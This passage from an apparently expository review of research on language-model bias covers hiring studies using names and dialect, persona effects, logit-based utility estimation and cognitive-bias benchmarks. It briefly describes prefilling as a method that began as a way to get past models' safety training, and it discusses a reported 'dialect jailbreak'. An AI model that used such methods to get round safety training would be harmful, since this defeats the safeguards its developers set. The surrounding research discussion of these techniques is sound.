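Calculating the last column requires access to answer probabilities. For each model, the researchers found the cut-off probability at which half of the jobs went to Ms. X, then compared the advertised pay of the two halves. They report the differences in logarithms, which are converted here to approximate percentages. Ministral's replies depended almost entirely on the order of the candidates, but its probabilities also varied with the job, and the half of jobs with higher probabilities for Ms. X advertised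 far lower pay.

The models also sorted men and women into different occupations. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured this sorting with the dissimilarity index, the share of one gender's callbacks that would have to move to other occupations for the two distributions to match. At equal callback rates, the index ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen2.5 to 38% for Gemma. About 2% of the advertisements specified a gender, and the sorting remained when the researchers excluded them.

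They then gave Llama 3.1 ten different personalities by adding a description to the prompt.

| Persona | Chose Ms. X | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 6% |
| High openness | 95% | Low |
| High agreeableness | 79% | Low |
| High conscientiousness | 23% | 0.7% |
| Low conscientiousness | 48% | 27% |
| Low emotional stability | 45% | 25% |
| Low agreeableness | 11% | 64% |

The disagreeable persona often declined, saying that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that this may reflect a principled stance against bias. However, they described the persona as selfish and immoral, which could itself have triggered the model's safety training. Refusals also varied by persona when they asked the model to answer as each of 99 historical figures. It refused 99% of the time as Adolf Hitler and less than 1% of the time as William Shakespeare. As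 the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft, it chose Ms. X for 99% of jobs. An employer who adds a personality to a screening prompt to set the tone could therefore change who gets an interview.

A forced choice magnifies slight preferences, as in the relative decisions that Bai and colleagues used, so these percentages do not apply directly to ordinary hiring. A model that picks men 59% of the time in this test might treat men and women almost alike when it judges each candidate separately.

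### Dialect in place of names

Matched guise probing varies the dialect of a text instead of a person's name. In the original matched guise technique, from the 1960s, people heard recordings in two languages or dialects and judged the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

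The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and read the probability of various next words. The prompt never mentions race. For a word x, the association with African American English is

q(x) = average over pairs of log [p(x after the African American English text) / p(x after the standard text)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after one tweet and 0.002 after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English.

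Ten of the twelve model versions in the study were open-weight versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The other two were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Limits on OpenAI's interface often prevented the researchers from computing every probability they wanted for GPT-4. The models' strongest associations with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced words such as "brilliant" and "passionate".

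Hofmann and colleagues also tested legal decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Dialect may have counted for more in these trials than it would in a real case, where the court would have a full case file rather than a single tweet.

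Training on human feedback appeared to change what the models stated about African Americans but not their reaction to dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans when the prompt named them rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may also differ in ways other than this training. *Aligning to What?* (2025), however, repeated the method on other models and found unfavourable associations in all of them, even when the prompt named African Americans.

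*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally gave the standard version better ratings. The differences grew when a model rated both versions in one prompt, increasing by an average of 52% for DeepSeek V3. Naming the dialect reduced the bias of Llama and DeepSeek when they rated tweets separately, but increased the bias of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini when they rated both versions together. A test that shows one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other.

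*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares how models respond to users who state their identity and users who write in a dialect. The study asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity, and the instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma sometimes failed to complete the sentence without openly refusing, for example by asking for the full prompt. This happened 630 times for the self-described Black user, 116 times for African American English, 95 times for standard English and 16 times for Singaporean English.

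Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect bypasses the model's safety training. At least for African American English, their control condition suggests a simpler explanation, that stating an identity raised the number of failures. Standard English without a stated identity produced slightly fewer failures than African American English, so dialect may not have lowered the number. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds. The stronger result is that changing "White" to "Black" in an otherwise identical prompt raised the estimated chance of a failure by 7.5 points.

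### Why studies favour different groups

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Ministral and Gemma 2 gave almost opposite answers to the same question about the same jobs. But a single model can also favour different groups in different tests. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards men when choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X, but towards women when Gao and colleagues had it judge one candidate at a time.

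The type of decision also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. All five gave the male versions higher salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same model's interview approval rate was 1.85 points higher for women than for men.

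The salary gap had more than one cause. The female versions differed from the male versions in their descriptions as well as their names and pronouns, using words such as "understanding" and "people manager" instead of "technical" and "technical lead". Keita and colleagues swapped the names and pronouns separately from these descriptions on 300 résumés. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in every case. Male names and pronouns raised it in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four that played a senior expert with fairness training. Where names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

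Changes elsewhere in the prompt can also alter the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in advertisements. When the wording subtly discouraged some groups, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, while male and female personas of the same race differed by at most 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Keita and colleagues also cite hiring experiments in which realistic context revealed gaps of up to 12 points favouring Black and female candidates.

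A model's selectivity affects the size of its gap. A name can change a decision only for candidates near the cut-off, and a model that approves nearly everyone has few such candidates. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a name raises every score by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the approval rate rises by about 2.0 points for a model that approves half of all candidates, but by only 0.8 points for one that approves 91%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.1 points reflects a stronger preference than Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 3.0 points.

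Selectivity also complicates comparisons with people. Employers call back few applicants, so a gap of a few percentage points can be large in relative terms. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about 3 points, which meant 50% more callbacks for White names. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. But the model approved 91% of profiles, so its gap meant only about 2% more approvals for White names, although it rejected Black names about a quarter more often.

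Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when training models against bias, shifting them from favouring White names to favouring Black ones. This is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier pattern comes from one model, and they did not vary the training. A more direct test would be to run the same pairs through the base and instruction-tuned versions of an open-weight model.

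### What names and dialects signal

A name can suggest a person's age as well as their race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were distinctive among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, who are now about 47 to 52. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because many people in a survey did not associate them with Black men. Gao and colleagues used some of the same names for entry-level jobs. Each pair of profiles gave the same age, but some names may still have seemed older than others.

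A more common objection is that names may also signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured class by the education of the mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship with callbacks. A wealthier neighbourhood also helped applicants with Black names no more than those with White names, which is hard to explain if employers were mainly reacting to class. These findings are about employers in Boston and Chicago, however, and a language model may have learned other associations.

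The importance of the objection depends on the claim. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name is worse off whether the model inferred race or class from it. But a researcher who wants to know what the model responded to has to separate race from class. Using many names at least prevents a few unusual ones from deciding the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and treated the group labels as describing what the names signal rather than who the applicants are.

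Adding other clues, such as membership of a society for Black engineers, makes the signal clearer but brings in information that might matter for the job. Models also fail to recognize some signals. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. For these models, a comparison of "Black" and "White" résumés may really compare résumés that signal a recognizable group with résumés that do not.

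Including a résumé without a name helps show whether a gap in scores comes from a penalty or a bonus. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did this and found one of each, both of which would have been missed by comparing only men's and women's names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with either name than with none.

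Dialect raises similar problems, since the standard version of a tweet may seem more formal or more careful. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models were biased against any dialect or any departure from standard English, and concluded that neither explained the results. Particular features, such as the "be" in "I be so happy", produced the stereotypes on their own. Still, many people who speak African American English write job applications in standard English, so tweets are better evidence about systems that read social media posts or chat messages than about systems that read résumés.

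### Simulated and deployed decisions

Bertrand and Mullainathan counted calls from real employers, whereas the experiments on models count answers to prompts that researchers wrote, and no one gained or lost a job. The prompts also leave out much of what shapes a real decision. Keita and colleagues' simulation, for example, had no particular vacancy, no budget and no pool of competing applicants. A recruiter may overrule a model's recommendation or never see the applicants it ranked low.

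These experiments can show that a model responds to a name or dialect under given conditions, but not how many people lose interviews because of it. That question has reached the courts. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Outsiders would need the actual prompts, job descriptions and cut-offs to test such a system, and employers don't have to publish these even if they use an open-weight model.

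## Reading answer probabilities to measure preferences

Most of the hiring experiments recorded which answer a model gave. With full logits, a researcher can also measure how strongly the model favoured that answer over the alternative. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used logits to estimate how much risk a model accepts in exchange for a higher return. Economists normally have to infer this from long series of choices.

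Their prompt offers two options for an annual financial portfolio. In their opening example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. Neither answer is wrong, because B pays more on average but is also riskier. The prompt asks for only "A" or "B", and for open-weight models the researchers started the model's reply with "I choose Option" so that the next token should be the letter.

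### Logits as utilities

In a random utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option has a fixed utility for a person plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The shocks explain why someone may choose differently when offered the same options twice. Economists observe only the choices, so they assume a distribution for the shocks and estimate the utilities.

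Buchanan and Foster show that sampling a token with softmax is mathematically the same process, with logits in the place of utilities. Let z_i be the logit of token i and T the temperature. Let g_i be a random shock, independent for each token, from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock below g is exp(−exp(−g)). Suppose the software picks the token with the highest value of

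z_i + T × g_i.

Token i beats token j when g_j is less than g_i + (z_i − z_j) / T. For a given g_i, the probability that i beats every other token is the product, over all the other tokens j, of

exp(−exp(−g_i) × exp((z_j − z_i) / T)).

The next step is to multiply this product by the density of g_i, which is exp(−g_i) × exp(−exp(−g_i)), and integrate over all values of g_i. Substituting t = exp(−g_i) reduces the integral to

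The probability that a model samples answer token i at temperature T is ∫ exp(−K t) dt from 0 to infinity = 1 / K, where K is the sum of exp((z_j − z_i) / T) over all tokens j, including i. Here z_j is the logit the model assigns to token j.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1 / K by exp(z_i / T) gives exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T), which is the softmax formula.

This identity holds for any logits, including those of a model that always answers "A", so it cannot show that a model has stable preferences. That depends on whether the logits follow the content of the options consistently. If they do, the gap between two logits is a scaled utility gap:

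z_A − z_B = κ (V_A − V_B).

Here V is the utility of a portfolio and κ is the number of logit units per unit of utility. This interpretation requires κ to be the same for every pair of portfolios.

### From logit gaps to risk aversion

For the utility itself, Buchanan and Foster use a standard approximation,

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion, zero means that only the expected return counts, and a negative β means that the model seeks risk.

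In the example, R is 10² + 5² = 125 for A and 20² + 12² = 544 for B. B therefore has 7 more points of return and 419 more units of R, and its utility exceeds A's by 7 − 419β. The study's estimates for two open-weight models give these probabilities:

| | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.311 | 0.098 |
| β | 0.0031 | 0.0114 |
| Utility gap in favour of B | 5.70 | 2.22 |
| Logit gap in favour of B | 1.77 | 0.22 |
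| Probability of B at temperature 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Risk aversion explains only part of the difference between 0.85 and 0.55. A model with Ministral's β and Qwen's κ would choose B with a probability of 0.67. The rest of the difference arises because Ministral's logits respond less to any difference between portfolios, so a probability near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the options have nearly equal utility. Comparing β avoids this problem. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, these values of β imply that it takes 0.2 points of extra return to offset one more point of standard deviation for Qwen3 8B, and 0.9 points for Ministral.

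To estimate κ and β, the researchers built 170 portfolios with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. From these they selected 680 pairs that separate the effect of return from the effect of risk. They then fitted the regression

logit gap = θ₁ × (difference in μ) + θ₂ × (difference in R),

which gives κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂ / θ₁.

Position bias would distort this regression, so each pair appears in both orders. Suppose the logit of "A" is 0.9 above that of "B" in the original order and 0.3 below it after the portfolios swap labels. The position bonus for "A" has the same sign in both orders, while the effect of the portfolios reverses. Half the difference, (0.9 − (−0.3)) / 2 = 0.6, is therefore the effect of the portfolios, and half the sum, (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, is the position bonus. The bonus can vary between pairs, but the correction requires it to be the same in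 both orders of each pair.

For closed models, Buchanan and Foster sampled 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in both orders, or 16,000 answers per model, and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. Its coefficients are κ / T and −κβ / T, where T is the temperature. Their ratio gives β even if T is unknown, but recovering κ requires knowing T.

### Exact probabilities and sampled ones

One forward pass gives the exact probability in the example, 0.85. Estimating it from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 0.036. With 20 answers, the standard error is about 0.08.

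Sampling is least informative when a model strongly favours one option. In the same example, the estimates for Gemma 4 31B imply a logit gap of 7.6 and a probability of 0.9995 for B. If a researcher sampled 100 answers, there would be about a 95% chance that all of them were "B", which would show only that the gap was large. Each sampled answer gives the most information when the model is nearly indifferent between the two options, but finding such pairs requires a rough estimate of the preference first.

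Combining hundreds of pairs makes up for much of this. The standard error of κ was 1% to 6% of the estimate for the open-weight models, about 2% for the two Claude models, and 12% to 18% for the models from OpenAI and Google.

### Six tests of consistency

Before interpreting β as a preference, Buchanan and Foster tested whether each model's choices obeyed six rules of consistency.

- Completeness is the share of probability that goes to the offered letters.
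- Monotonicity requires a higher probability for a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity requires a model that ranks a above b, and b above c, to rank a above c.
- Continuity requires a point of indifference when one portfolio changes step by step from worse than another to better.
- Reflexivity requires equal probabilities when both letters describe the same portfolio. The score is twice the smaller letter's share, so a 50–50 split scores 1 and a 99–1 split scores 0.02.
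- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both. If the odds change by a factor of f, the score is 2 / (1 + f).

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000. Completeness was at least 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Scores on the two remaining tests were far lower.

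| Model | β | κ | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
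| Claude 4.5 Haiku (closed) | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet (closed) | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Qwen3 8B's reflexivity score of 0.014 means that it gives one letter about 99.3% of the probability when the two portfolios are identical. Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 means that the odds between two portfolios change fifteenfold when a worse one is added. Within a single prompt, softmax makes the odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for all the letters.

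Buchanan and Foster suggest that both failures come from the same sensitivity to position, because models with severe position bias also did badly on independence. The table supports this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two columns. Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios fairly evenly but still fails on independence, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does the reverse. Both scores also depend on κ, since the same inconsistency in utility changes the odds more when the logits respond more steeply.

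### The effect of position and wording

Buchanan and Foster argue that position bias has no economic consequence because it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows that it decides other choices too. They counted how often the open-weight models picked the same letter in both orders of a pair, which means that position settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio had a higher return but also a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. Picking the wrong portfolio in a near-tie loses little of the model's estimated utility, but the 14% includes choices where the two portfolios differ in value.

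In the hiring experiments, choosing between the equally qualified Mr. X and Ms. X was close to a reflexivity test. This helps explain how the order of the two candidates could determine almost every answer from one model.

The size and direction of the position bias also depend on which pairs of options are tested. Qwen3 8B favoured the first option by an average of 0.30 logits on the 680 selected pairs, but favoured the second by an average of about 0.99 logits on randomly drawn pairs. A single figure for a model's position bias therefore reflects both the model and the test questions.

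The utility formula also fit random pairs less well. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps on the selected pairs, but only 48% to 71% on random ones, where the portfolios tend to differ less. The estimates of β barely changed, but κ rose for all seven open-weight models, probably because logits respond less than proportionally to large differences. That would mean κ is not quite the constant that the theory assumes.

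Wording matters more. The researchers repeated the estimation with the portfolios in a compact list, and again with neutral synonyms such as "comparing" and "select".

| β for each model | Main wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
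| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse model under the main wording and about average under the other two. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to nearly risk-neutral. These two models have the lowest κ, and because β has κ in its denominator, small changes in how their logits respond to return and risk can change β a lot. The finding that models avoid risk holds up reasonably well, but the nearly fourfold difference in their risk aversion depends heavily on one prompt. Because a change of layout can almost remove the risk aversion, the word "innate" in the paper's title is too strong.

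### Training a chosen preference into a model

With open weights, a researcher can also give a model a known preference and check whether the method recovers it. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045. For each training pair, they calculated the logit gap that the target utility implies and adjusted the weights to bring the model's gap closer to it. Extra terms penalized position bias, probability on tokens other than the offered letters, and changes in the odds after a worse option joined the menu. Each training run took less than three hours.

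On new pairs, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper states that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but based on the standard errors it reports (0.000003 and 0.000017), both lie slightly outside. The estimation errors are negligible in practice. In the opening example, the larger one changes the utility gap by 0.025, equivalent to about 0.025 percentage points of return.

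Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.994 and 0.987 in the two trained versions. Independence rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the risk-averse one. So training can largely remove this model's position bias, at least when it targets that bias directly. The experiment is good evidence that the estimator works, but weaker evidence that a company could give a model a general attitude to risk this way, because the test used the same kind of portfolio question as the training.

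### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The main objection to answer probabilities is that the letter with the highest probability at the first token may not match the model's written reply, which is what users read. An instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. A researcher can still compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at the first token, but the model would not have started its reply with any of them.

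In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often six chat models' most likely first letter differed from the option chosen in their written replies. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, shuffling the options ten times, and used a trained classifier to identify the written choices. The mismatch rate for Llama 2 7B Chat reached 66.2%. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, rates ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the mismatch on opinion questions. When the prompt included a sample exchange ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's most likely first letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written choices were spread more evenly.

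A model's written answer can also change less often than the option letter with the highest first-token probability when the options are reordered. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found this for Gemma 7B and two Llama 2 models. In models where the written and first-token choices disagreed more than half the time, the written choices had less position bias than even first-token scores corrected for that bias. The two methods performed about equally well for Mistral 7B, which usually began its reply with the letter as instructed.

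These models are now old, and later work offers a partial remedy. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tests starting each reply with a fixed phrase ending in "my answer is:". On MMLU, this raised the share of questions for which Llama 3.1 8B's most likely next token was a valid answer letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. For Phi-4, the share rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. The phrase also helps with a subtler error, in which the token "A" has a high probability only because it could begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

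The prefilled opening in the portfolio study, "I choose Option", serves the same purpose, and the study's completeness scores show that it worked for most models. But prefilling began as a way to get past a model's safety training, and it can suppress refusals as well as preambles. If a model would normally decline to answer, the probabilities measured after a prefilled opening describe a reply that users would rarely see.

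Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting an answer from a model, using 32 million simulated replies to political surveys in the United States and Germany. They presented the options as letters or in full, and in normal or reversed order, and measured how well each method's answers agreed across these versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models of 32 to 70 billion parameters scored:

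| How the researchers obtained the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after the phrase "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First-token probabilities, valid options only | 0.53 |
| Written answer in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classified | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, partly because the probabilities matched people's answers poorly. That matters for simulation, but the probabilities could still describe the model accurately. The low agreement between versions of the same question is a more general problem, because a stable preference should survive a change in the order of the options. Averaging each question over both orders, as in the portfolio study, would remove some of this instability, but not the part caused by replacing letters with full text.

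### Models that reason before answering

In a model that reasons before answering, the first token after the prompt is usually a poor predictor of the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their reasoning with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. The tokens' probabilities fell sharply down the ranking, but the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat. Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on a single first token and did about as well with the others. In one base model, however, the share of correct answers fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth.

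A researcher can skip the reasoning instead. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go and read the answer probabilities immediately after it. This measures what the model would answer without reasoning, which may differ from what it answers in normal use.

Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the next token after the model has reasoned. This brings back sampling error. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.99 after 70% of a model's chains of thought and 0.02 after the rest, as in the earlier example, averaging the exact probabilities over 100 chains gives a standard error of about 0.044, compared with 0.046 for counting the final answers. Using the logits barely reduces the error here, because nearly all of it comes from variation in the reasoning. The first-token methods also produced more invalid answers with reasoning models.

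Buchanan and Foster limited their main study to models that answer directly but, as a check, asked four of them to explain their reasoning first. Dividing a model's position bonus by its κ converts the bonus roughly into points of expected return.

| Model | Bonus for first option, direct | Bonus for first option, after reasoning | β, direct | β, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
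| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 point | −1.9 points | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning strengthened the effect of position in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B the bonus moved to the second option. All four remained risk-averse, but Llama's and Ministral's β fell by more than 40%. The models are small and reason only when the prompt asks them to, so the result may not hold for models trained extensively in reasoning. But it shows that a preference measured at the first token can poorly predict the choice a model makes after writing out its reasons.

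### Two ways to measure misgendering

Probabilities and written text can give different results even when the first token is not the problem. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on misgendering (referring to someone with the wrong gendered terms). They converted three existing datasets so that each worked with both methods, and tested six open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families.

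One item introduces Aamari, whose pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs, describes Aamari as very stoic, and continues "[blank] rarely showed any emotion". In the probability test, the researchers fill the blank with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn, and check which version the model assigns the highest probability. In the generation test, they cut the text off before the blank, let the model continue, and check the first pronoun it writes.

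The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of items with "xe". On the dataset that includes Aamari, the correlation between the two methods was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, partly because some models got almost every item right on one of the tests, which left little variation to correlate. On another dataset, TANGO, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. TANGO's probability test was built from sentences the models had written, whereas the other dataset used fixed templates that a model would be unlikely to produce. The probability test therefore seems to predict behaviour better when its sentences resemble the model's own writing.

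Some of the conflict comes from errors in scoring the generated text. Subramonian and colleagues read 2,400 continuations and found that the first pronoun sometimes referred to another person, and that misgendering sometimes came later in the text. Models also repeated the name instead of using a pronoun, which neither automatic test treats as a separate outcome. After a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his, some models still described Elizabeth as a girl, which a test that only compares pronouns in a blank cannot detect.

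### Choosing between probabilities and written answers

Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to how people will use the model. If a company's software ranks applicants by the probability of "Yes", that probability is the behaviour to study. If a chatbot writes financial advice, the researcher has to read its responses, including any refusals and caveats.

Answer probabilities are also the better measure when an effect is too small to detect by sampling, provided the prompt makes the next token an answer. In *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, Wang (2025) did this by putting 20 solved examples before each question. Each example gives the number of objects Alice has from a set, followed by the question of whether this is "the desired quantity" and the answer "Yes" or "No". The model has to infer the rule behind the answers. By comparing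 the probabilities of the two words, Wang found that OLMo 2 13B was right 77.2% of the time when the rule was "more than half", but only 41.8% of the time when it was "less than half". When the question included the rule, the figures were 84.2% and 77.0%.

Wang suggests that "less than" is harder to learn because it contains a hidden negation. Difficulty alone would lower accuracy towards 50%, the level of guessing. A score clearly below 50% on 500 questions suggests that the model tended to answer "Yes" when Alice had more, whatever the examples showed.

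Answer probabilities are also useful for rating scales. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, reads the probability of every point on a scale such as 1 to 5 and measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p log₂ p. Suppose one model gives the five ratings probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. Both answer "4" at temperature zero, but their entropies are 1.1 and 2.2 bits, out of a maximum of 2.3. A name that moved some probability from 4 to 3 could easily change the second model's answer, while the same shift in the first model would be visible only in the probabilities.

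Katz warns that probability can be split between several forms of the same answer, such as "Paris" with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster dealt with this by adding up, separately for "A" and "B", the probabilities of every token that reads as that letter. Llama 3.1 had seven or eight such tokens per letter.

Before relying on probabilities to predict written answers, a researcher can sample replies to a random selection of the test questions and compare each reply with the most probable answer letter. If all 100 replies in a sample match, the true mismatch rate is probably below 3%. For Llama 2 7B Chat on opinion questions, a dozen replies would have been enough to reveal the mismatch.

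## Experiments on anchoring, framing and other errors of judgement

### The same decision with and without a trigger

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after seeing the number 10 or 65. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

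Experiments on language models use matched pairs, as the hiring studies did. The control version presents a decision, and the treatment version adds only the element that should trigger the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduces 30,000 such pairs covering 30 biases. In one anchoring item, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company sets a budget for promoting a new service on social media, choosing from eleven options between 0% and 100%. In the treatment version, this choice follows the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

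Suppose a model chooses 50% in the control version and 70% in the treatment version. The most common form of Malberg and colleagues' score is

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers,

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a shift in the human direction positive. Here k is −1 and the score is 20/70, or 0.29. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses items from the same collection but divides the shift by the length of the scale, which gives 0.20. If the model had moved from 10% to 30% instead, the first score would be 0.67 and the second would still be 0.20. Scores from the two studies therefore aren't comparable in size, only in sign.

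A model can also get a high absolute bias score just because its answers vary a lot. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its average score was close to zero because upward and downward shifts cancelled out. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, the program averaged 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the language models.

### Surveys of many biases

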